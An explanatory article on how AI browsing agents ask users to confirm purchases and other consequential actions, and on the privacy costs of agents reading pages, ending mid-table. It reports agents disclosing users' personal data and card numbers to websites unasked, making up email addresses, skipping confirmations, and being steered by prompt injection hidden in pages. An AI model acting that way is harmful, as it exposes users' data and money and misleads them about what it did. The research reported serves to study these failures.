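# Human confirmation steps in AI browsing agents and their privacy trade-offs

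## What is a browsing agent, and where does a person step in?

A browsing agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out tasks for a person. It reads pages, fills in forms, buys things and sends messages, using the same buttons and text fields that people use. Since January 2025, OpenAI, Perplexity, Google and Meta have each released at least one. The provider is the company that runs the agent and usually the model behind it.

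Most of a browsing agent's steps, such as comparing pairs of shoes, change nothing outside the browser. Steps that do, such as making a purchase, sending a message, deleting something or changing a permission, are called consequential actions. Most browsing agents ask the user to approve a consequential action before taking it, because a mistake is still easy to fix at that point. This pause is called a confirmation. It helps only if the agent asks when it should and the user notices when something is wrong. An agent that asks before every purchase can still buy the wrong shoes if the user approves without reading.

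### How the agent works through a page

A browsing agent runs in a loop. Software captures the current state of the page and passes it to the model, the model chooses a small action, such as a click, a scroll or a few typed words, and the software carries it out in the browser. In a research post on the model behind Operator, the agent it released in January 2025, OpenAI explained that the loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user. When testing whether Operator could rent computing power and set up software without help, testers let the loop run for up to 400 steps per attempt, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's account of the product's risks and safeguards.

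Browsing agents commonly observe a page in one of two ways. Operator used screenshots. The software takes a picture of the browser window, and a model that can interpret images responds with an action, such as a click at a certain point. This works on nearly any site a person can use, without the site's owner having to build a special connection for software. However, it handles exact text poorly. In OpenAI's tests, Operator almost always read long random-looking strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, from the screenshot, although it could have copied and pasted them, and it got characters wrong.

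The alternative is to give the model the page's underlying structure. A browser holds every page in memory as a tree of elements (headings, links, text fields, buttons), and it also prepares a simplified version of that tree for the screen readers that blind people use. An agent can receive either version as text. The model can then pick the button labelled "Add to basket" without having to locate it in an image. It also receives the exact characters and the parts of the page below the visible window. But the tree can contain text that visitors don't see, and it can miss content that exists only in an image, such as words in a photograph. A user looking at the screen and an agent reading the tree may therefore get different information from the same page.

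Products can also combine screenshots with text. OpenAI's Mac desktop app, for example, can attach an open window to a chat as a screenshot along with any text the window's program makes available, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

### Whose browser, and whose accounts

A browsing agent can work either in the user's own browser or in a remote browser on a computer that the provider runs. OpenAI's current remote version is called cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it keeps its own cookies and sign-ins and cannot access the open tabs, browsing history or saved passwords on the user's device. The task continues even if the user shuts the laptop, and pauses only when the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

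Some agents work in the user's own browser. OpenAI's Chrome extension lets ChatGPT do this, including on sites where the user is already signed in. Google's equivalent, auto browse, opens its own marked tabs in Chrome and simulates a keyboard and mouse there. Although the pages open in the user's browser, the model may still run elsewhere. Jacobs notes in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that Chrome streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers.

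Some products fall between these two designs. The ChatGPT desktop app contains a browser that runs on the user's machine but is separate from Chrome. The user can sign in to sites in this browser, though the app may suggest switching to Chrome if the user is already signed in there, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Google's agent Gemini Spark runs in the cloud, but since July 2026 it can use the accounts that the user has signed in to in Chrome, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*.

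A browsing agent's access to a user's accounts depends on the logged-in session, the state in which a site treats the browser as the user without asking for the password again. When someone signs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. Whoever operates that browser has the same access as the user. At a shoe shop this might include the order history, the home address and a stored payment card, so an agent inside the session can often place an order without handling a password or a card number. In OpenAI's cloud browser, a sign-in carries over to later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

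### One order, from request to receipt

The Operator system card gives buying a pair of shoes as its example of a risky task. The agent searches for shoes, goes to the shop's checkout page and completes the purchase. Operator's 2025 rules are a good guide to where a person could intervene in such an order, because they included every kind of human step that matters here.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy running shoes in size 42 for under $100. Before starting, the agent may refuse the task, which leaves the person to do all of it. Buying shoes is allowed, but OpenAI barred Operator from buying or selling stocks and trained it to decline banking transactions. The system card also shows it refusing to order a regulated chemical. On an artificial test set of high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers, it refused 94% of the time.

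The agent then searches, opens shops and compares prices. Operator did this on its own, but the cloud browser asks by default before it visits a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about suspicious ones. The user can also allow every site, though OpenAI advises against this. OpenAI keeps permission to visit a site separate from permission to buy there.

When the agent reaches the shop's login page, the user takes over the browser, types the password and hands control back. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) also lists card details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that sites use to keep automated visitors out) as reasons for a takeover. The cloud browser now handles passwords through a separate sign-in form and uses takeover mainly when the agent gets stuck. The user doesn't have to log in at all if a session from an earlier order is still active, or if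 the agent runs in the user's own browser and the user never logged out of the site.

Suppose the shop now emails a security code, and the agent opens the user's mailbox to fetch it. Operator treated email as a sensitive site and switched to watch mode there. It paused when the user became inactive or moved to another page, and resumed when the user returned. Watch mode requires someone to be present but doesn't ask them anything, so they have to spot any trouble themselves.

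A mailbox also contains text that other people wrote. Prompt injection is text or images in a page, email or file that the model treats as instructions even though the user did not give them. In a harmless example from the system card, a user told Operator only to check email. The agent found a message with a link to a survey, mistook it for the user's request, and asked whether to fill in the survey.

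Once the basket holds one pair of shoes, the address is filled in and the page shows a total, the agent stops and asks the user to confirm. Operator asked in ordinary sentences in the chat. Chrome's auto browse presents the cart for review, according to *Chrome’s New AI Can Shop and Log In for You* (Captain, 2026). The user can approve the order, correct it or cancel it. After approval, the agent presses the button, the shop charges the card, and the agent reports the order number from the receipt page. The user then has to return the shoes to undo a mistake.

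A confirmation differs from the ordinary questions an agent asks during a task, such as which shade of blue. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, has an entry titled *ChatGPT Agent*, which notes that Operator's successor could in some cases proceed when a user didn't answer a request for feedback, but needed the user's input to check out a cart. Agents can ask a lot of ordinary questions. The Verge tested several AI browsers in December 2025 and found that the assistants kept asking things or making mistakes even with a simple job like ordering shoes, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. The models have improved a good deal since, so this is better evidence about the agents of 2025 than about today's.

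Not every order involves all of these steps, and some have become rarer. If a login session persists, the user doesn't have to take over the browser to sign in again. Watch mode is a poor fit for a remote agent marketed as letting the user walk away, and OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser describes no such setting. For a routine purchase on a familiar site, the confirmation may therefore be the only time a person looks at what the agent is doing.

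### From Operator to the personal agents of 2026

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. On 17 July 2025 it folded Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, which worked on its own virtual computer and kept the confirmations, takeover and watch mode. Neither product is still available. The Operator website has closed, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser.

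During 2025, companies also began to build agents into whole browsers. Perplexity had Comet, and in October OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, which was only ever available on the Mac. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas, with a target date of 9 August, and move its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and the new cloud browser (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). James Sun of OpenAI explained that getting people to change browsers was much harder than building the features into the one they already had (BGR, *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*). BGR still listed Comet as an alternative that month.

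In January 2026, Google began rolling out auto browse, a browsing agent in Chrome, to American subscribers on its two most expensive AI plans. Users have to approve sign-ins, form-filling and purchases, and the agent also pauses before it posts on social media. In December 2026, Google extended the feature to subscribers on the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

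When OpenAI's cloud browser launched in July 2026, it could neither sign in to websites nor pay, and a task that needed either stopped. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI added the sign-in form on 25 August. According to the current help page, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm certain actions, including payments, although on some sites the user still has to complete the last step. Within a few months, part of the person's role had shifted from doing the final step to approving it. Google's Spark is more conservative about payments and hands control back to the user before one is made.

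The products of autumn 2026 go further by working even when nobody has just given them a task. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. It connects to a person's email, calendar, payment and shopping apps, and each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser. A separate agent monitors what Muse plans to do and in certain cases prompts it to seek authorization first, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). On 29 September, OpenAI announced dots, which also have their own cloud computer and browser. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester had approved.

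Both were available in October 2026. When dots do background research, they can use only tools that read and cannot send or change anything. For everything else, they have built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own rules about which actions need approval.

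## Why does the agent stop before the final submission?

Any rule about when an agent may act alone must distinguish risky steps from harmless ones. The method OpenAI published with Operator explains why the agent pauses so late in an order, after doing nearly all the work.

### Ranking actions by harm and reversibility

OpenAI separated tasks, the goals a user sets, from actions, the steps the model takes to reach them. It ranked both by how much harm they could do to the user or others and by how easy a bad outcome would be to reverse, and gave riskier actions stronger safeguards. The system card contains no numerical scale or cut-off, so the ranking depends on judgement, but it's easy to apply to the running shoes example.

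Searching for shoes in size 42 carries the least risk, because a bad search wastes only a minute and the agent can run another. Putting the wrong pair in the basket is about as harmless, since the agent can remove it before the shop charges anything. Paying for the wrong pair costs money, and to undo it someone has to return the shoes and wait for a refund. OpenAI expected a wrong pair to cause only inconvenience and frustration, but it still required confirmation before a purchase, as it did for sending emails and deleting calendar events. Trading shares, which OpenAI barred, could do much more damage, because prices can move within seconds of a sale and nobody has to sell the shares back at the old price.

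The agent stops before the final submission because mistakes usually become much more harmful and much harder to undo after that step. Until then, an order or email is a draft that involves only the user and the agent. Afterwards, other people act on it, such as when a shop charges the card and packs the order or a recipient reads the email.

Some irreversible actions do little harm. Nobody can unsend an email with a typo in it, but the typo rarely matters. A large transfer to the wrong person is both harmful and hard to reverse. OpenAI used these two examples to illustrate the range of severity, yet it wanted Operator to ask before sending any email, however trivial. So in practice, OpenAI sorted actions mostly by type and didn't try to judge the stakes of each message.

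OpenAI later drew finer distinctions for outside programmers who build their own agents. In the mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for these developers, risky actions fall into three groups:

- The user has to take over for a few steps, such as the last step of a password change.
- The agent has to ask immediately before payments, messages, deletions, changes to sharing settings and similar actions.
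- Permission in the original request is enough for some smaller risks, such as uploading a file or logging in to a site the user asked the agent to visit.

Personal data is an exception to waiting until the end. According to the same guide, typing sensitive data into a form already counts as sending it, so the agent should ask before it types. A web page can read a field while someone is filling it in, and deleting the text afterwards doesn't undo that. An agent entering a home address or a medical detail may therefore take an irreversible step several screens before the final button.

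### The errors OpenAI found

To find out how often the model went wrong without any safeguards, OpenAI ran it on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

- The model sent an email to the wrong recipient.
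- In two separate cases, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

None of these cases involved an attacker. Correcting the date on the medication reminder takes seconds, but the user has to notice the error before missing a dose. An action that is easy to reverse can still do harm if nobody knows it needs reversing. A confirmation step helps by showing the user the date before the agent sets the reminder, provided the agent treats reminders as something that needs confirmation.

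The test found five serious errors in only 100 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The test is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which run on much better models. But it shows why OpenAI wanted a safeguard against ordinary mistakes before it released Operator.

OpenAI claimed that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%, but the system card does not show how this figure was calculated. It doesn't specify whether risk means the number of errors or the harm they cause, and it doesn't describe rerunning the 100 prompts with confirmations switched on. Even a rerun could not have measured the reduction precisely, because a 90% cut would have left only about one of the 13 errors.

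OpenAI may have based the 90% figure on a separate test, in which Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, though this is a guess. If users caught every mistake they were asked to confirm, confirmations would prevent about 92% of the harm. So if the guess is right, 90% is a best case. If users stopped only half of the wrong actions they saw, the reduction in harm would be about 46%.

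### Which harms can a confirmation prevent?

OpenAI considered three sources of harm: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, and a website that tries to mislead the agent. Confirmations mainly guard against the model's mistakes. A user buying shoes, for example, knows which pair they wanted and is well placed to notice if the agent chose the wrong one.

Confirmations don't protect against a user with bad intentions, because someone who tells an agent to order illegal goods will approve the order. OpenAI relied on refusals instead, and Operator refused 97% of such tasks in an internal test. A table in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists confirmations as a safeguard against mistakes and prompt injection, but not against harmful requests. OpenAI had also listed them against the same two risks for the o3 version of Operator.

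Confirmations only partly protect against a hostile website. Suppose hidden text on a shop's page causes the agent to add a second, more expensive pair of shoes to the order. The agent still has to ask before paying, and the user can see that the total is too high. But if the hidden text causes the agent to do something that doesn't require confirmation, the user gets no chance to object. OpenAI called confirmations and its other safeguards against mistakes "speed bumps for potential attackers", which is fair because they make an attack harder without removing the hostile text or preventing it from misleading the model.

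The table for ChatGPT agent also lists two different failures in one row: the agent makes a mistake, or it fails to ask for confirmation when it should. A confirmation can't help with the second, because the agent never asks for one. The only other safeguard in that row is watch mode.

### Who is bound by the agent's order?

The last click also matters legally because it usually turns a filled-in form into an order. In the United States, whether that order is binding often doesn't depend on the user's approval.

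The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that takes effect where a state enacts it. Massachusetts, for example, has adopted its rule on automated contracts almost word for word in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*. The Act covers "electronic agents", software that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. Under section 14 of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form one with an individual.

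If a browsing agent skips the confirmation and presses the shop's order button, the user may well have bought the shoes. Section 9 treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. The drafters explained that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. They saw the software as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

In 1999, the Act's drafters had simpler tools in mind, such as a company's computer that orders goods when it receives certain inventory data. They also foresaw software that could learn from experience and act autonomously, and suggested that courts might adapt the definition of an electronic agent to it. The Act leaves ordinary contract law in place, so a user could still argue that an order isn't binding, but the absence of human review isn't enough on its own.

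Section 10 lets individuals avoid some transactions made in error. For example, someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 when buying from an automated shop can avoid the order if the shop's software gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They have to tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. The shop can remove this right by displaying a confirmation screen, which the drafters meant the rule to encourage.

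This exit doesn't help much when a browsing agent makes the mistake, because it covers only errors that the individual makes while dealing with someone else's software. If the user's own agent orders size 44 instead of 42, the general law of mistake applies, unless the buyer and the shop had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. A buyer has a better case under that law if the seller had reason to know about the mistake, but a normal-looking order for one pair of shoes gives the shop no such reason. The Act has no specific rule for a confirmation from the buyer's own agent, so it doesn't settle how much an approval in the chat would count against a user who later complained.

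Article 8 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires a trader to present certain information, including the main features of the goods and the total price, directly before the consumer orders. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, its label must contain only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear alternative. When a trader breaks this rule, the order doesn't bind the consumer, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Conny*. The consumer may still choose to go ahead with the order, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the ruling, *CJEU considers what an online order button should tell consumers* (2024).

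Article 8 doesn't mention software that presses the button for the consumer. A shop could argue that it labelled the button correctly and that the agent's click counts as the consumer's. The consumer could reply that they never saw the button, and that Article 8 also requires them to acknowledge explicitly that they will have to pay. A confirmation that states the price and says that payment will follow would weaken the consumer's argument, although it comes from the agent's provider and the duty to obtain the acknowledgement falls on the shop.

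Whether the user owes the shop money is a separate question from whether the card company must refund the charge. Card customers generally have some protection against purchases they didn't authorise, so the dispute would be about whether an agent's unwanted purchase counts as unauthorised. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the media and technology attorney Douglas J. Wood argues that it doesn't, because a user who gives an agent their card details makes it an authorised user of the card. If the agent then exceeds its instructions, he says, the card issuer will argue that the customer authorised the tool that made the purchase. Wood believes US federal law would then give the customer no loss protection.

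That is one lawyer's opinion, not a court ruling. It's most convincing when an agent with free use of a card misunderstands its instructions. It would be harder to call a purchase authorised if the agent made it after the user had refused.

Some newer payment systems ask the user to authorise each purchase. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots AI agents pay with a substitute for the card number. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI promises cardholders will keep their existing protections, and that the approval creates a record that could help in a later dispute.

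A record of what the user approved could help either side in a dispute. If the user approved a total of $95 and the shop charged $120, the record supports the user. If the user approved size 44 without reading the request, it's evidence that they authorised the purchase they now regret.

### Does having to approve defeat the purpose?

When Operator came out, Futurism objected that a required confirmation "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts on the user's behalf. A user who has to check the agent for mistakes can't walk away. An early user quoted by Futurism also found Operator too slow and complained that it sometimes failed to ask for help when it clearly needed to. Watching a slow agent do a short task could take longer than doing it oneself.

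To limit how often an agent asks for approval, OpenAI recommends in its developer guide that the agent do as much safe work as it can and pause only when the next action would create a risk outside the browser. The agent shouldn't ask for permission to begin, and it should combine several risky actions into one request if they're all imminent and well defined. The November 2026 version keeps this approach and links to a demonstration in which an agent fills in a fictional reservation and asks for approval before submitting it.

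On this view, the user checks the result without supervising the work. The agent can visit five shops and fill in the address form while the user does something else. OpenAI also let people run several Operator tasks at once, such as ordering a mug from one site while booking a campsite on another, so a pause in one task didn't have to hold up the others.

I think this is a good answer for some tasks and a poor one for others.

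The confirmation step works when checking the agent's work is much quicker than doing it. A user can compare a size and a price with what they asked for in a few seconds. But if they asked for the best running shoes for flat feet, the checkout page shows only the pair the agent chose. To judge whether it was the best, they would have to repeat much of the search.

Watch mode also weakens OpenAI's answer, because it requires the user to stay on the page. According to OpenAI, once ChatGPT agent's visual browser had entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. A user who had to keep the page open for the whole task saved little time, even though the agent did some of the typing.

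Some people prefer to take the last step themselves. Lynette Owens, a consumer education expert at TrendLife, told CBS News that she would let an agent compare deals but wouldn't let it make a purchase, especially an expensive one. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Perez reports in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that the company plans to let users set spending limits and approve certain kinds of purchase in advance.

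## What personal information does the agent see, and who receives it?

When a user approves an order for running shoes, the confirmation request shows a size, a price and perhaps an address. By then the agent has read every page it opened, including parts that had nothing to do with shoes. That rarely matters for shopping, but it matters more when someone is booking a medical appointment, because the page with the booking button may also show test results.

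A browsing agent moves personal data by sending pages to the provider's model, typing details into websites, and leaving records in chat histories, memories and cookies. A confirmation step can limit what the agent submits to a website, but it can't withdraw what the model has already read.

### Reading, typing and storing

An agent reads the page at every turn of its loop, usually on the provider's servers. For example, OpenAI says that the user and ChatGPT can see the same page in the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser, and that ChatGPT can work across tabs. A screenshot captures everything on the screen, so an agent that needs only a clinic's free appointment slots may also send the provider any test results shown there.

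The model has to read a page before it can ask a sensible question about it, so confirmation always comes after reading. If the user then refuses to book, the clinic never receives the booking, but the provider has already received the pages. In *GapLeak*, a study of agents that fill in forms, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of approvals in general, because by the time the user sees the form, the sensitive material is already in the agent's working context, the running record the model uses to choose its next step. They suggest that people would protect more information by controlling which sources the agent may open.

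Some existing controls can limit what the agent sees. OpenAI's cloud browser asks by default before it visits a new website, and screenshots stop when the user takes control. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI captured no screenshots during this time. This protects a password while the user types it, but once the user hands back control, the agent can see whatever page the login opened.

The website receives what the agent types and much of what it clicks. An online shop can log searches, filters and page views and draw conclusions from them. If the agent asks for confirmation only before the final submission, the shop already has this information.

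After the task, copies remain in several places. The provider keeps the conversation and may keep screenshots and a list of visited sites. A memory feature can save facts about the user for later tasks. A remote browser keeps cookies, so it may stay signed in to the clinic. The clinic has its own record, which the user can't remove by deleting the chat.

Information an agent stores can end up on other websites. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent that works on two sites holds the contents of both in its memory. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven AI browsers interact with this rule. Roesner said in a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* that some of the agents mingled information from different sites, probably because they were revising and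 compressing their memory.

### Eight agents under test

The broadest set of measurements comes from Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*. They ran 15 tests on each of eight products: ChatGPT agent, Google's Project Mariner, Perplexity's Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Browserbase's Director, the open-source Browser Use, and two products from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least two in every product:

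- **Components (8):** Seven agents could use only models that ran off the user's device. Director also used a browser that was 16 major versions out of date.
- **Protection from unsafe sites (8):** Six agents gave no warning on a known phishing test page. Two didn't warn about revoked certificates, which means that a site's proof of identity is no longer valid.
- **Tracking across sites (3):** Two agents separated stored data less strictly than Chrome does. Director saved browser data without telling users or letting them delete it.
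- **Privacy dialogs (5):** Four agents accepted all cookies in at least one test, and one automatically let sites send notifications.
- **Disclosure to websites (6):** Four agents gave a site personal data, and two of them did so whether or not the site insisted on it.

Ukani and colleagues counted 30 problems, leaving out any that the user would also have had in the ordinary browser underneath, which is a fair baseline. But seven of the 30 are the same problem, dependence on a remote model, counted once for each of seven products. This dependence reduces users' privacy, but a provider can't patch it the way it can update an old browser. Two of the researchers, Haddadi and Shamsabadi, are also affiliated with Brave Software, which makes a competing browser.

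A local model does not guarantee privacy. Browser Use was the only product that could run with a model on the user's device, but it had five problems, more than any other agent except Director.

For the phishing test, the researchers asked each agent to open and summarise a harmless page that Google keeps on its list of dangerous sites. The two Anthropic products showed their browser's built-in warning, while the other six showed no warning. An agent that follows a link in a fake bank email might then ask the user to log in, and the user might assume the agent had checked the site.

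Perplexity had fixed this in Comet by December 2025, but OpenAI dismissed the report. OpenAI has since added a check to its cloud browser. Before the sign-in form appears, a separate model examines where the data is going and whether the page looks like phishing, according to Notebookcheck.

The cookie tests used a banner on which refusing was as easy as accepting. Three of the four agents that accepted everything, including ChatGPT agent, did so only when the page hid its content until the visitor chose, although refusing would also have let them continue. Director and the browser extension Claude for Chrome refused in the same situation, and Comet blocked the banner. Accepting cookies lets other companies follow the user's browsing, even though the choice seems too minor for a confirmation.

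To test whether agents disclose personal data, Ukani and colleagues invented a user called Sarah. They gave the agents her email address, postcode and login details through several channels, such as earlier chat messages, personalisation settings and a connected Gmail account. Then they asked the agents to find the cheapest shoes on a site with two listings. One listing either offered a discount for entering personal data or hid its price until the visitor did so.

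Three agents passed on details that Sarah had given earlier in a chat. Claude for Chrome shared only her age and postcode, and only when the site withheld the price. In follow-up tests, Director and Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's tool for operating a whole desktop, also shared her race, gender and sexual orientation. Director entered her credit card number too, and Claude Computer Use was going to do the same until a critical alert stopped it.

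ChatGPT agent disclosed user data once, when it worked out the user's postcode from their IP address and entered it to see the price. The study's summary lists this among disclosures that the site didn't require, but the full results show that the site did require the postcode.

Asking the user would have prevented these disclosures if the user had said no. Claude Computer Use asked the user in two of its six tests with Sarah's earlier chat messages and disclosed the data in the other four. Agents that kept her details private mostly entered placeholders such as test@example.com or reported that they couldn't see the price.

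The study used invented people and a shoe site, and the products have changed since 2025, so we can't tell from it how often today's agents leak data. But the test site just had a form, with no hidden commands.

### Sharing more than the task needs

Data minimisation means collecting and passing on only the personal data that a task requires. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025), a set of simulated web tasks from Meta, was an early attempt to measure it in browsing agents. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude were prone to using sensitive information unnecessarily, though a defence based on instructions to the model reduced the leaks. Running whole tasks also gave a more realistic picture than asking models questions about privacy.

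Later, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the text that agents type. For *SPILLage*, they wrote 180 shopping tasks for the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each prompt mixed facts the agent needed with facts it didn't. In their running example, someone who wants glucose test strips has also recently divorced. The agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking a product made for divorce parties. It can also hint at the divorce by searching for products for single mothers.

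The researchers ran the tasks with three OpenAI models in two agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to a browser, for a total of 1,080 runs. Another model labelled the disclosures at each step. Every combination of model and framework overshared. On Amazon, GPT-4o in the Browser Use framework explicitly revealed irrelevant facts 905 times through clicks and similar actions, and 182 times through typed text. The headline finding that agents reveal five times as much through behaviour as through text is based on these counts.

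On eBay, though, the same model and framework disclosed more by typing (58 cases) than by clicking (28). Each disclosure also counts equally, whether the agent clicks an unnecessary Bluetooth filter or reveals a divorce. Still, disclosure by clicking is a problem for confirmations, because an approval request can list what is in a form, but it would be hard to list everything a shop might infer from 40 clicks.

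In a small test with 13 invented users, the study found that telling the agent to be careful increased the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Roh and colleagues suspect that the instruction drew the model's attention to the irrelevant facts. Removing those facts from the prompt worked better and also raised shopping success rates by up to 17.9 percentage points. The study used GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which are now old models.

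Cheong and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their agents completed job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake forms. The user gave the agent a short summary of what to share, but the form included a field the summary didn't cover. The agent could leave the field blank, ask the user, or search other records it could access, and it often searched them. When the missing item was an email address, three of the models made one up instead, in every run.

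The forms also included visible hints that extra information would be helpful. Under these conditions, the agents' average over-disclosure score was 36.2%. The score is the midpoint between two percentages: the share of sensitive categories the agent submitted, and the same share weighted by how sensitive each category is. For example, an agent that submits four of ten categories with 60% of the total weight scores 50%. The average therefore measures how much the agents disclosed in successful runs, not the percentage of runs that leaked data.

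Agents over-disclosed on the medical form even without the hints. When they had the patient's full set of documents, their average scores on the ordinary form ranged from 31% to 77%, depending on the model. They also nearly always entered details about family members. Part of this comes from a strict definition that counts any optional field as over-disclosure. Many patients would gladly name an emergency contact, but this patient hadn't chosen to.

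Agents did much better when the user's summary contained everything an ordinary form required, succeeding 83.3% of the time across all four kinds of task. The failures came from ordinary errors rather than disclosure. Such a summary is hard to prepare because the user can't know in advance what a website will ask for.

Cheong and colleagues also tried explicit rules about which sources the agent could open and which fields it could submit. On the medical form with hints, the rules eliminated over-disclosure, but the success rate fell from 41.7% to around 30%. The agents still opened sensitive documents but stopped submitting their contents, so the company running the model still received the data even though the clinic did not.

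A check just before submission reduced average over-disclosure from 32.4% to 1.2%, while the success rate stayed at 65%. A second model compared the form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose content didn't come from the summary. The check missed sensitive details that the agent had written into required fields, which it left alone so that the form would still go through. It also gave the form's contents to another model.

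### What the providers keep

The provider's terms determine what happens to the pages after the model has read them. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent but still publishes detailed terms for it. Under these terms, chats, browsing history and screenshots stay in the user's account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 90 days. DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, an outside guide, also gives 90 days after deletion for the current cloud browser, compared with 30 for an ordinary chat.

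Deleting a chat doesn't sign the remote browser out. The user has to log out of the sites or clear the cookies separately.

A limited number of OpenAI staff and outside contractors may look at ChatGPT agent content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle legal matters, or improve the models. OpenAI says in one place that it trains on Plus and Pro subscribers' data if they have opted in, and in another that it does so unless they have opted out. Either way, these subscribers can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

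OpenAI's retired Atlas browser kept browsing separate from chats. Training on the pages a user visited was off by default, according to OpenAI's data-controls guide, *ChatGPT Atlas*. An optional memory feature summarised pages on OpenAI's servers. Filters were meant to keep bank details, medical records and similar data out of the memory, but the pages had still left the user's computer. OpenAI deleted the page contents straight after summarising them and the summaries within seven days. On recent Macs, users could have the summaries made on the device instead.

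Anthropic's users mainly choose whether to allow training. Since a policy change in autumn 2025, Anthropic can train on consumer chats if the user permits it. The permission also covers data collected through Claude for Chrome, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*. It doesn't cover the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies them into the conversation.

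Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years with the user's permission, according to its *How long do you store my data*. Without permission, it usually keeps the data for 30 days, according to DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services.

Perplexity says that Comet stores its data on the user's computer and that users can turn off data retention in their account. These statements cover storage, but page content still had to leave the computer for the agent to work, because Comet was one of the seven agents in the study by Ukani and colleagues that relied on an off-device model.

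OpenAI keeps screenshots in a user's account indefinitely unless the user deletes them. An Anthropic user's choice about whether their data may be used for training can extend retention from one month to five years. Neither company's approval requests affect how long data is kept.

### Monitoring the agent means reading the screen

Providers read web pages both to complete the task and to monitor for misuse of the agent and hostile text on the pages. A monitor has to read the text to recognise that it is hostile. OpenAI lists prompt injection monitoring among ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and the phishing check in its cloud browser has to examine the login page.

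If the monitor is another model on the same provider's servers, the additional loss of privacy is fairly small, because the provider already has the page. Longer storage and human access reduce privacy more. OpenAI kept deleted Operator data for up to 90 days, compared with 30 for ChatGPT, to watch for abuse, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI says it may store deleted Operator data* (2025). OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though the chat never appears in the user's history, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

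Even if a user doesn't allow training on their conversations, Anthropic may analyse those flagged for safety review and use them to train the models that enforce its rules. It lists safety review as a ground for training separate from the user's permission.

Providers have good reason to keep some data, since one that deleted everything immediately would struggle to investigate an attack that a user reported two weeks later. But the users who most want protection from hostile pages, such as those who let an agent into their email, also expose the most private material to the monitoring system. Running the model on the user's own device would keep the pages from the provider, but the provider would then have nothing to monitor.

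### Booking a medical appointment

Suppose a user asks an agent in a remote browser to book a dermatologist appointment for a rash one afternoon next week. The user connects their calendar and signs in to the clinic's website. The agent finds a slot, fills in the form and asks for approval before submitting it. The table assumes that the agent follows OpenAI's advice to developers and also asks before typing sensitive data.

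| Data | Who receives it | Does a confirmation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
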